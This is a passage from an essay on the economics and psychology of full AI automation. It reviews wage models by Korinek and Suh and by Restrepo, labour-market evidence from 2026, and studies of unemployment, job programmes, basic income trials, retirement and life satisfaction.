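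Cheaper production also leaves customers with money to spend on other things, which other people have to make. New products need new kinds of work. Autor and colleagues have estimated elsewhere that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

All this preserved work in general, but not everybody's pay. According to Autor, real weekly earnings between 1979 and 2017 rose by 43% for American men with a postgraduate degree and fell by 25% for those who had not finished high school. He thinks technology was partly responsible, though weaker unions, lower minimum wages and foreign competition may have contributed too. Women's earnings rose at every level of education, but only slightly for the least educated.

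In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation tends to raise pay in a job when it takes over the easy tasks and lower it when it takes over the hard ones. Software took over accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping and left them with problems that fewer people could solve, so their pay rose and their numbers fell. Computers took over more of the skilled part of inventory clerks' work and left tasks that more people could do, so the number of inventory clerks rose and their pay fell. A clerk's pay therefore depends on the tasks that remain, and full automation would leave none that only a clerk could do.

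New jobs would not help much either. Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that a new job is usually a new combination of old abilities. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has to define a goal, draft a text, read the result and decide whether to try again. People could do all of that long before the job existed. If machines already had the abilities a new job required, they could do it as soon as it was created.

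### Worse at everything and still useful

Many economists doubt that people would run out of useful things to do. They cite comparative advantage, the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain by specialising where its disadvantage is smallest. David Ricardo used it in 1817 to explain why countries trade.

Suppose a robot can write 60 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and Maria can write one report or cook two meals. The robot is faster at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could write three reports, while Maria could write only half a report in the time she takes to cook one.

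So Maria should cook. If she moves an hour from writing to cooking, she writes one fewer report and makes two more meals. The robot can then cook two fewer meals and use the six minutes it saves to write six reports. People have as many meals as before and five more reports.

The argument holds even if the robot is a thousand times better than Maria, as long as the robot's time is limited. It shows that Maria's work adds something, but not that she can earn a living from it.

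Her pay depends on the price of the robot's time. Say that an hour of it costs $5. The robot cooks 20 meals in that hour, so the labour in each meal costs 25 cents, and no employer would pay Maria more than that for the same meal. She cooks two an hour, so she can earn at most 50 cents. The general rule is:

highest hourly wage = price of a machine hour × machine hours needed to do what the person does in an hour

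She could earn only about 8 cents an hour writing reports. Cooking, where she has a comparative advantage, pays about six times as much, but she is still destitute. She earns $4 for eight hours of cooking, so if food and a rented room cost $20 a day, she would have to work 40 hours a day to pay for them.

Something like this has already happened to people who did arithmetic for a living. The cost of calculation has fallen by more than 10% a year for decades, and Autor says a person could now earn "essentially zero" by doing it. Most of the people who used to do it could move to other tasks.

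Working horses are a precedent for labour that stopped earning a living. In his 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark notes that Britain had more than three million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He writes that every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. The comparison with people applies only to wages, because people can also own shares in the companies that replace their labour and vote for pensions.

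### A twin for everyone

In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, Russell said that some economists believed they had a mathematical proof that technological unemployment was impossible. He answered them by imagining unpaid artificial twins, who would leave nobody with a job.

Giving each person one AI twin would probably not put everyone out of work. The world's population doubled from four billion to eight billion between 1974 and 2022, and work did not run out. If each twin could do only one job at a time and nobody could make more of them, employers would compete for the twins. Whoever controlled them could charge nearly as much as a person earns, even if the twins wanted nothing.

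Wages collapse when people can make as many machines that do human work as they like. This is roughly true of software, which a company can copy onto every chip it can buy. Factories could eventually do the same with robots, though more slowly.

Russell and the defenders of comparative advantage can therefore both be right. Maria could always find something useful to do, but nobody would pay her enough to live on. She would probably turn down a job at 50 cents an hour if she had another income, and she couldn't live on the wage if she had none, so most people would call her situation unemployment.

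Russell also uses the term "comparative advantage", for people's first-hand knowledge of human experience. He seems to mean that people would do some caring work better than machines, which would raise the limit on their pay. Economists use the term in a weaker sense, in which people can have a comparative advantage even if they are worse than machines at everything, and having one doesn't raise that limit.

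Prices would fall along with wages, which makes the outcome harder to predict. If robots grew the food and built the houses, $4 might buy much more than it does now. Maria can always cook two meals an hour, so an hour's wage will always pay for the labour in two meals, however cheap robots become. But she also needs ingredients and somewhere to sleep, and these require land and energy, which data centres and robot factories need too. If their owners bid up the price, she could lose her room even though her wage bought as much cooking as before.

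### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh model how wages might change on the way to AGI. They divide all human work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine would need to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do those up to a level of difficulty that rises over time. The economy needs the tasks together, so a lot of one does not make up for very little of another.

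In a restaurant where machines can cook but only people can carry plates, for example, automation can raise or lower waiters' pay. If the owner buys many cooking machines, the restaurant serves more meals and needs its waiters more, so their pay rises. If the owner buys only a few and all the former cooks apply to wait tables, pay falls. Wages therefore depend on how fast machines learn new tasks compared with how fast people invest in more machines.

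Let K be the number of machines and L the number of workers, counted so that one of each does the same amount of work. Labour stays scarce, and people earn more than machines do, as long as:

share of tasks machines can do < K / (K + L)

Labour stops being scarce once machines can do half of all tasks if there is one machine per worker, or ten-elevenths of all tasks if there are ten. In one example with ten machines per worker, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%.

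Once labour is no longer scarce, the economy becomes very simple:

output = A × (K + L), and wage = A

Here A is the amount one machine adds to output, and a worker now adds the same amount. In the simulations, a wage equal to A is a little over a third of what workers earned at the start.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures, two of them with AGI. They base those two on a May 2023 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

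| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, with a long tail that stays out of reach | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

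In the baseline scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. The "bout of automation" scenario is perhaps the most useful of the four for thinking about the next few years, because wages collapse even though some tasks are never automated. Wages recover only when investors have built enough machines to make the remaining human tasks scarce again.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, reaches the same conclusion about speed. A rough calculation from the model's formulas, using the values in the simulations, suggests that wages grow fastest if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9% a year. If it keeps shrinking by more than 18% a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. These figures depend on assumptions about saving and productivity that nobody can check in advance, so it is more credible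 that a limit exists than that it is exactly 18%.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If machines can also do research, they keep raising A, and wages rise with it even after the collapse. But a fixed supply of something production needs, such as land or minerals, hurts wages even in the business-as-usual scenario. When a tenth of income goes to the owners of this resource, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely to matter, with research helping at first and fixed resources eventually holding growth back, but they don't model them together.

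### Paid what a copy would cost

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, focuses more on where wages end up than on how they get there. He assumes that a machine with enough computing power can do any kind of work, including physical work, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or maintaining infrastructure, is essential to growth, so an expanding economy needs more and more of it. Supplementary work is valuable but inessential, so the economy could keep growing even if the number of novelists, for example, stayed fixed. He suggests that the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics belong in this second group.

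Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. This is compatible with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which, as Restrepo points out, doesn't require both sides to specialise. Suppose people did all the farming and machines did everything else. As computing power kept doubling, the economy would produce more of everything except food, and food would become so expensive that somebody would put machines on the farms. People could go on farming, but they would have to sell at the price of machine-produced food. The machines are like a country large enough to produce both goods and set their relative price.

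If all work is bottleneck work, the economy ends up with a simple formula:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the computing power of all the machines, H is the computing power it would take to copy everything workers do, and A is how much output each unit of computing produces. From this Restrepo gets wages and the labour share:

a person's wage = A × computing power needed to copy that person's most demanding work

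labour share = H / (Q + H)

If H and Q are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q then rises to 9,900, output is 50 times as large and wages are unchanged, but the labour share falls to 1%. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. At that point the combined work of eight billion people would be a negligible share of the total.

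This also applies to supplementary work. People may keep some of it permanently, but only because they do it for less than the computing power to replace them would cost. If hotel receptionists became expensive enough, hotels would buy the computing power instead.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, he reasons, some of them could raise total output by setting up a "no-AGI zone" and producing things the old way, and an efficient economy would already have made that change.

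Restrepo's result is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two start from different places. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh start from something like today's economy, where machines already do about 61% of tasks and make each worker much more productive. Their model also contains a version of Restrepo's guarantee, because the wage after full automation is exactly what people would earn if no task were automated, but modern workers earn far more than that. People in a no-AGI zone would still want tractors, and they would have to pay as much for them as anybody else would pay for machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the return on a machine more than triples.

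The guarantee also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for it. Restrepo accepts this but thinks AGI would help to expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This might reassure a farmer who owns her fields, but a tenant in a city would pay the higher rents without receiving any.

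The guarantee covers only the total, so some people could lose heavily while others gained. How much they lose depends on what holds automation back. If software can already do the work but there aren't enough chips, firms automate gradually, and people can move to other tasks as the old ones disappear. If there are plenty of chips and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole profession almost at once. People whose work the software could not yet do would earn a large premium until it could.

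### What would keep wages up

Restrepo's results require abundant computing power as well as AGI, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*. There is still far too little to replace everyone. Using an estimate from 2023, Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, which by his figures equals between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains. Even if someone had discovered perfect AGI software that year, nearly everyone would have kept their job, because the computers would have been used for whatever work paid best.

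Scarce chips give workers mostly temporary protection. Korinek and Suh show that owners of scarce computing equipment earn very high returns, which leads investors to build more until it earns no more than other equipment. They add that this could take a long time.

Scarce energy is more dangerous for workers than scarce chips. Either shortage makes machines expensive, which helps wages, but an energy shortage also makes food and heating expensive, while a chip shortage has little effect on living costs. In general, workers are better off when the scarce input is one that only machines need.

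Governments could also slow automation by law. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government that cared only about wages would, in the baseline AGI scenario, let automation run for about 14 years and then start holding it back. Wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. At that point, a government could make people richer by allowing full automation and giving them even a small part of the extra output. In the long run, the case for slowing automation would have to rest on something other than income, such as purpose, or on doubts that the owners of the machines would ever share what they produced.

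The remaining possibility is that people will want some work done by a human because a human does it, and Imas expects this demand to last. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for any lack of human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would refuse superhuman doctors for their sick children because the doctors weren't human. His argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for a recital, because no amount of computing can supply a human singer. For such work, his first assumption is false and the price of computing doesn't limit pay.

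Without that demand or legal protection, wages would be an unreliable way to make a living under full automation. People could probably find work, and it might even pay tolerably if housing and energy stayed cheap. But that would depend on the price of chips and land, which workers can't control, and an ordinary wage would buy a shrinking share of what the economy produced.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

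The American labour market is sluggish but has not collapsed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year, but prices rose 3.7%.

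Economists disagree about these figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak", citing the lack of hiring and the fall in real pay. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas thinks the country may be settling into a period of slow job growth in which higher productivity makes up some of the difference. None of this shows how much AI contributed, because retirement or lower immigration could also shrink a workforce.

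Studies that compare occupations come closer to an answer. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents the latest results from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use ADP payroll records. They find no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

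Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the researchers see little effect on base pay so far. The losses are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and those in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice have done well. Beginners tend to depend more on textbook knowledge, which AI has also learned.

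Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap narrows when they account for education, some of the trends began before people used generative AI widely, and national surveys show a smaller difference than the ADP records do.

The evidence on graduates is mixed. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that employment among new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI is initially 5 percentage points lower, and earnings are 13% lower. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, even when it includes graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

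These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu's main results cover recent graduates of every subject, so trouble in a few subjects might not show up in the average. A computing graduate who settles for a job in a shop also counts as employed, and the Census Bureau attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors.

France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms.

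There is less evidence on pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth since 2023 was 6.7% lower in those that use AI most, but found no detectable job losses. Low earners fared worst. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their data end in 2025. Their result also fits poorly with the ADP records, which show changes in employment more than in base pay, so it needs confirming.

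None of this evidence can show what would happen under full automation. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten machines per worker, wages rise until machines can do most tasks and only then fall, so wages could be healthy today and still collapse later. Equally, people could move to other work, as they have before, even if hiring of 23-year-olds is weak now. A more telling sign would be pay for experienced people in some occupation falling along with the price of the computing that could replace them. Restrepo expects this once machines can do all of an occupation's tasks, but none of these studies has found it yet.

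## What happens to people when paid work ends

If wages collapsed, a government could still pay everyone a basic income, provided it could tax what the machines produced. That doesn't settle how people would fare with money but no job. For more than ninety years, researchers have studied people who lose or leave their jobs. These people usually lose several things at once, including pay, routine and the respect of their neighbours, so the most useful studies are those in which as few of these as possible change.

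### Marienthal in 1931 and 2021

Most residents of Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single factory, lost their jobs when the factory shut in the Great Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, studied how they lived afterwards and published the results in 1933. The villagers had more time to read, but library borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. The women still had households to run, and their days were more structured than the men's.

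Jahoda later listed five things a job gives people besides pay: a timetable, contact with others, a recognised position in society, regular activity, and a part in something larger than their own affairs. She thought losing these caused most of the distress of unemployment. Another psychologist, David Fryer, replied that the main cause was losing the money, because people short of money can't plan their lives.

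*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that both were partly right. Among unemployed Australians, money trouble was the best predictor of distress. Status, a timetable and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact did not. Other studies have found that unemployed Europeans do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some see more.

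Unemployment can do great harm even where benefits are generous. After plant closures in Denmark, workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die in that year, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. Unemployed people's mood over an ordinary day may be no worse than that of people with jobs, because they spend more of the day on things they enjoy, but they rate their lives as a whole clearly lower. Someone who judged a world without jobs only by people's daily mood might therefore miss the harm.

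In October 2020 Austria's public employment service began offering a job to everyone in the municipality around Marienthal who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the programme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They paired similar people among the first 62 participants and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. After about eight weeks of training, participants could take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or join a new social enterprise, where people restored furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who was offered one refused.

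Kasy and Lehner surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early starters had jobs. They scored each person from 0 to 1 on an index of what work provides, which combines Jahoda's list with freedom from money trouble. The early starters averaged 0.68 and the others 0.57. On a similar scale of well-being, the averages were 0.73 and 0.58. The early starters had worked on only about half of the days since the programme began, so Kasy and Lehner think the effect of having a job was roughly twice as large as these differences.

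The gains lasted. A year later, participants scored 0.65 on the index of what work provides, while similar unemployed people in nearby towns scored 0.52. Over three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 days for the group in nearby towns.

This is encouraging for supporters of a job guarantee and awkward for Elster's argument that people can't get self-respect from a job created to provide it. The jobs also produced things the town wanted, which Elster would say is why they helped. But the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the work itself, because participants' income also rose, from €888 to €1,280 a month. The largest improvement in the index was that people had less money trouble. They also felt more recognised by others. The improvements in having a timetable and a shared purpose could be due to chance, since only about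 20 people in each group answered the survey. There was no clear change in anxiety or depression.

### The same money with and without a job

One of the women in the 1930s study said she wanted her factory job back, and "not only for the money". Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) quote her in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* and describe an experiment that could test whether she was right. They worked with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled massacres in Myanmar and had no legal right to work. The refugees typically spent about eight hours of their waking day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle, and 78% met the criteria for depression.

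The researchers divided them into three groups at random. They gave the first group a job for eight weeks, about three days a week. Four times each working day, the workers walked around their part of the camp and recorded on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, and the researchers explained that aid organisations would use the information to improve their services. The workers earned about 450 taka ($5.30) a week, probably enough to double what they could buy. The second group received the same amount for answering a short weekly survey. The third group answered the survey for 50 taka.

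Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the third group, the job raised the index by 0.21 units. The cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. The job also reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 9% of the others. A year-long counselling programme in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

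After the eight weeks, about two-thirds were willing to work another week without pay. Most of these people turned down an easier activity that would have paid 200 taka.

This study isolates the value of a job more cleanly than any other, and it strongly supports the view that a basic income would not replace everything a job provides. The researchers found little sign that the benefit came from meeting people or helping the community, but workers did feel more valuable to their families. The cash group brought home just as much money, so it seems to have mattered that the workers had earned it.

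The result is not decisive about jobs, though. Nobody in the experiment received both cash and an unpaid role, such as running a children's club. If many people would have done the counting for nothing, an unpaid role might have helped them nearly as much. The camp also offered very little else to do, whereas Bostrom's leisure culture would offer a great deal. Hussam and colleagues warn against assuming that the results would hold for other people or other kinds of work.

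### People who could afford to stop

Lottery winners are different because they can leave a job without becoming poor. The Google DeepMind review covers several studies of American and Swedish winners, and 85% to 89% of them kept working. The average prize, in today's money, ranged from just under $400,000 in Sweden to $7.2 million in one of the American studies. Even the Americans who kept working had won $5.2 million on average.

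This seems inconsistent with surveys in which most workers say they would leave their job if guaranteed their full salary. Perhaps people misjudge how much they want to leave, or realize they would miss the job once they are able to quit. The Swedish result is weaker evidence than the American one, because $400,000 would not support a 35-year-old for life. Winners still used their money to work less. Many of the Swedes took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others shortened their hours, which is close to the working year Krier described.

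Evidence from retirees gives much stronger support to the view that people can live well without a job. In large American surveys, more than 90% of retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that well-being changed very little for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for about 25%, and improved steadily for about 5%, often after they left a stressful job. It found no group that stayed worse off, although it included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring.

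Retirement also has drawbacks. People's memory and other mental abilities tend to decline faster after they retire, and studies that compare countries with different pension ages suggest that retirement is part of the cause. This gives some support to Russell's fear that people with no need to use their minds would let them deteriorate. On average, retirees also report slightly less purpose, though people who leave badly paid or physically hard jobs often report more. The risks of full automation may therefore be quite different for a warehouse worker and a professor.

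A small amount of regular activity seems to benefit people a lot. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied, with a stronger sense of purpose. Researchers see the difference at just one hour a week, and more than two hours adds little. Volunteering may not cause all of the difference, because healthy, cheerful people are more likely to volunteer. But if it causes even half, people may need far less than a full-time job to get many of a job's benefits. Occasionally looking after grandchildren is also associated with better mental health, while being their main carer often brings strain.

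How people fare after they stop working depends heavily on whether they chose to stop. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that illness, an employer or family duties forced them out. They report worse physical and mental health than those who left willingly, even when researchers allow for differences in health and income. Similarly, a study of mothers found that those at home who wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with those who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home.

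### When the unemployed retire

Most retirees have lost a job but gained a pension, an accepted reason not to work and some grandchildren, so it is hard to know which of these protects them. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German data that follow the same people over time to study those who were unemployed until they reached retirement. They had no job before or after retiring, and their income and daily routine hardly changed, but they became clearly more satisfied with their lives.

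When unemployed people retired, their life satisfaction rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, according to a summary by the journalist Catherine Rampell quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). That is about twice the rise for newlyweds. Life satisfaction did not rise this way for people who retired from a job.

Hetschko and colleagues explain this by saying that people expect a healthy 60-year-old to have a job, and he or she feels like a failure without one, but nobody expects a pensioner to work. In their data the rise was larger for men, which fits the explanation if people expect men, more than women, to have jobs. It was also larger among people who had no say in when they retired, so it is unlikely that they retired because they already felt better. A broader European study found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people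 passed the early retirement age, though their benefits didn't increase significantly and they were no more socially active.

Rampell suggests another explanation, that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy. A man who is still looking for work keeps getting rejected, and once he retires he can stop applying. The German data may not be enough to separate the two explanations, but both suggest that being out of work would be less painful if nobody could get a job, because nobody would be ashamed of not having one or spend years looking. This is probably the most encouraging result for Danaher and Bostrom, since part of the misery of unemployment seems to come from living in a society where people are supposed to work.

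### Giving people money for three years

Two large trials have tested what working-age people do with a regular income that does not depend on having a job. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the American trial, which the non-profit OpenResearch helped to run. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) describes a German trial that recruited people of the same ages.

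| | American trial | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| People who received the money | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes | 107 adults aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on below-average incomes |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | 1,580 people who received payments only for completing surveys |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
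| Effect on work | 3.9 percentage points fewer in the labour force; 1 to 2 fewer hours a week | No fall in employment |
| Effect on well-being | Better in the first year, then back to the comparison group's level | Life satisfaction up by 0.43 standard deviations and purpose by 0.25 |

The American payments raised household income by about 40%. Recipients and their partners cut their working hours by similar amounts, and recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group. Most of the extra time went into leisure. Vivalt and colleagues used surveys and a phone app to track how people spent their days, and could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. They found some signs that younger recipients went back to education.

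This is mildly disappointing for anyone who expects people to use their freedom to study and help their neighbours. But an hour or two a week is very little time for building a new way of life, and leisure could include seeing friends. The small change in hours is good news for governments worried about the cost of a basic income today. Under full automation that worry would disappear, because the economy would no longer need people to work.

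OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that the money led to a 2% increase in an index of how much recipients valued work for its own sake. Recipients also became more likely to say that people should have to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Interviews suggest why. One woman, called Kenzie in the study, used some of the money to train for an insurance licence and had a job by the end. She gave the payments some of the credit but thought she had succeeded because she worked hard, and said her ex-husband would have wasted the money.

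The German payments had much larger effects on how people felt. A gain of 0.43 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group past about 17% of the others. Most of the overall improvement remained 18 months after the payments ended. Recipients saved about a third of the money, slept longer, and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends.

Bohmann and colleagues think the difference between the trials comes mainly from who controlled the money. The Germans lived alone and could spend it as they liked, while the American households had three members on average. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and more generous benefits. These explanations are plausible, but researchers would need to vary the factors one at a time to be sure.

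Neither trial shows what happens when people stop working, because nearly all the recipients who had jobs kept them. In the companion paper *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found at most a small shift to part-time work. Bohmann and colleagues suspect that staying in work helped people benefit from the money. So the German result supports a secure income but leaves open whether people would do as well with the income and no job.

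Maximilian Kasy worked on both the German trial and the one in Marienthal. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), he and Lukas Lehner conclude that the two policies suit different people. People whose lives are already fairly full can do a lot with extra money and freedom, while those who have been out of work for years may need the timetable and recognition that come with a job. This division seems sensible today, when the second group is small. If full automation put most people out of work for good, many now in the first group might end up in the second.

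### Income, satisfaction and purpose

In her 2025 paper *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson asks whether the wealth that human-level AI could bring would make people happier, and whether it would give their lives meaning. She uses international surveys, which cover far more people than any trial but show cause and effect less clearly.

On happiness her answer is yes, if people share the wealth. Across countries, average life satisfaction rises closely with the logarithm of income per person, with a correlation of about 0.8. The same pattern appears between richer and poorer people within each of the 25 largest countries. As a formula:

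life satisfaction = a + b × log(income)

Here a and b are constants. Under this formula, each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 adds as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. If a government takes $10,000 a year from someone on $100,000 and gives it to someone on $10,000, the richer person loses only about 15% as much satisfaction as the poorer person gains. If the world economy grew tenfold and everyone's income grew with it, each person's income would double more than three times. If a few thousand families took all the growth, average satisfaction would hardly change.

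Stevenson finds no income above which more money stops making people happier, though she allows that one could exist. Other changes can cancel the gain in happiness. Americans have become richer since the early 1990s, but fewer say they are very happy. She thinks inequality and loneliness are part of the reason. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of the decline came before the pandemic.

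People in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their life had an important purpose or meaning when the Gallup World Poll asked in 132 countries. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappears once they take religion into account, so wealth itself probably doesn't reduce meaning, and it doesn't seem to add any. People in rich countries are about as likely as people in poor ones to feel bored, or to feel proud of something they did the day before.

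The Japanese word *ikigai* means whatever makes a person's life worth living. People use it for a job, but also for family, a hobby, faith or a craft. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people how much ikigai they feel, from 0 to 10. Richer people reported slightly more, but income was much more weakly linked to ikigai than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community were far more strongly linked to ikigai than income was. People with little ikigai were much more likely to do little or none of either. Again, this may be because people who already have a sense of purpose are more willing to join in.

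In the German trial, money did increase people's sense of purpose. This is compatible with the earlier finding if money helps only when people use it to change how they live, for example by seeing more of their friends. Both findings suggest that people could find purpose without a job, and that a government could not provide it just by making everyone rich.

### Housewives and the washing machine

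Stevenson's best historical comparison is with women whose housework was replaced by washing machines, vacuum cleaners and packaged food during the twentieth century. Before then, a housewife might spend the whole day washing clothes by hand, mending them and cooking from raw ingredients. It was exhausting, but her family plainly depended on it.

At first these women did not get much more free time, because clothes were now expected to be whiter and meals more elaborate. In 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together spend now. Many felt that this work no longer had much point. In 1963 the writer Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name". Keynes had noticed something like it among rich men's wives in 1930, and by Friedan's time it had spread to ordinary suburbs.

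Machines took over much of these women's work, but their income continued because most of them lived on a husband's wage. Their situation was closer to full automation with a basic income than ordinary unemployment is, and their unhappiness supports the pessimists' view. But law and custom had also long restricted their chances to run a business, open a bank account or choose a career, so it is hard to tell how much of their unhappiness came from appliances and how much from these restrictions.

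Friedan wanted women to keep their household appliances and build lives around education, politics, creative work and, for many of them, paid jobs. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. For many women the way out was a job, which far fewer could find under full automation. The feminist writer Germaine Greer thought a job was the wrong way out anyway, because women would still be measuring their worth by what they produced.

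Stevenson sides partly with Greer. She worries less about idleness than about a society that still respects mainly people with careers after the careers have gone. She wants it to honour carers, neighbours, mentors, coaches and friends. The evidence from Japan supports her choice of roles. But she says little about how a society could decide to respect people for these roles, and carers have long lacked that respect.

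### Why nobody has observed a world without jobs

Everyone in these studies lived in a world that ran on human work. Other people's work helps to pay for a retired teacher's pension, and an unemployed man has neighbours who leave for work in the morning. The studies may therefore make life without a job look worse than it would be if nobody had one. In a British study, unemployment did less harm to people whose partner was also out of work, or who lived in a region with high unemployment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* (2019), Stevenson pointed out that rich countries have almost abolished work in childhood and greatly reduced it in old age, and hardly anyone wants to reverse either change.

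Unemployment can still harm people, however, when many others around them are also out of work. In the Danish study of plant closures, deaths rose more where local unemployment was high. In Marienthal nearly everyone was out of work, and the village sank into apathy. Its people were very poor, so their experience is a bad guide to a rich society, but it is a reason to doubt that joblessness is harmless as long as everybody shares it.

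The studies may also make life without work look better than it would be. Retirees have worked for decades, and most people think of their rest as earned. Someone who had never had a job could not feel they had earned it. Children don't work either, but they spend much of their time preparing to. A volunteer who drives patients to hospital knows that some of them might not get there otherwise, which would no longer be true if the cars drove themselves.

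People do well without a job mainly when they have chosen to stop working, and under full automation many would have no choice. A young woman who longed to be a surgeon might be in the same position as the mothers at home who wanted to work. This is a good reason to keep some real jobs open to people who want them, even in a society where most people are happy without one.

The trials are also temporary. A 30-year-old who knows that her $1,000 a month will stop after three years would be rash to give up her career, so the trials probably understate how much people would cut back on work if the money were permanent. They also involved small numbers of people scattered through the general population. No town had reason to open new clubs or change its school hours for the 107 recipients in the German trial. If everyone had a permanent income, there would be enough time for new customs to develop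 and for people to lose old skills.

The Gulf states may be the nearest thing to a society that lives on wealth its people do not have to produce. Oil paid for much of what their citizens had, but governments also gave many of them jobs. In 2001 most of these countries employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private employees. Many young citizens have preferred to stay unemployed while waiting for a government job. But these jobs also offered better pay, more security and lighter work, so their popularity does not show whether people would still want them if they could have the same income without working.

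## Whether an activity keeps its point when a machine does it better

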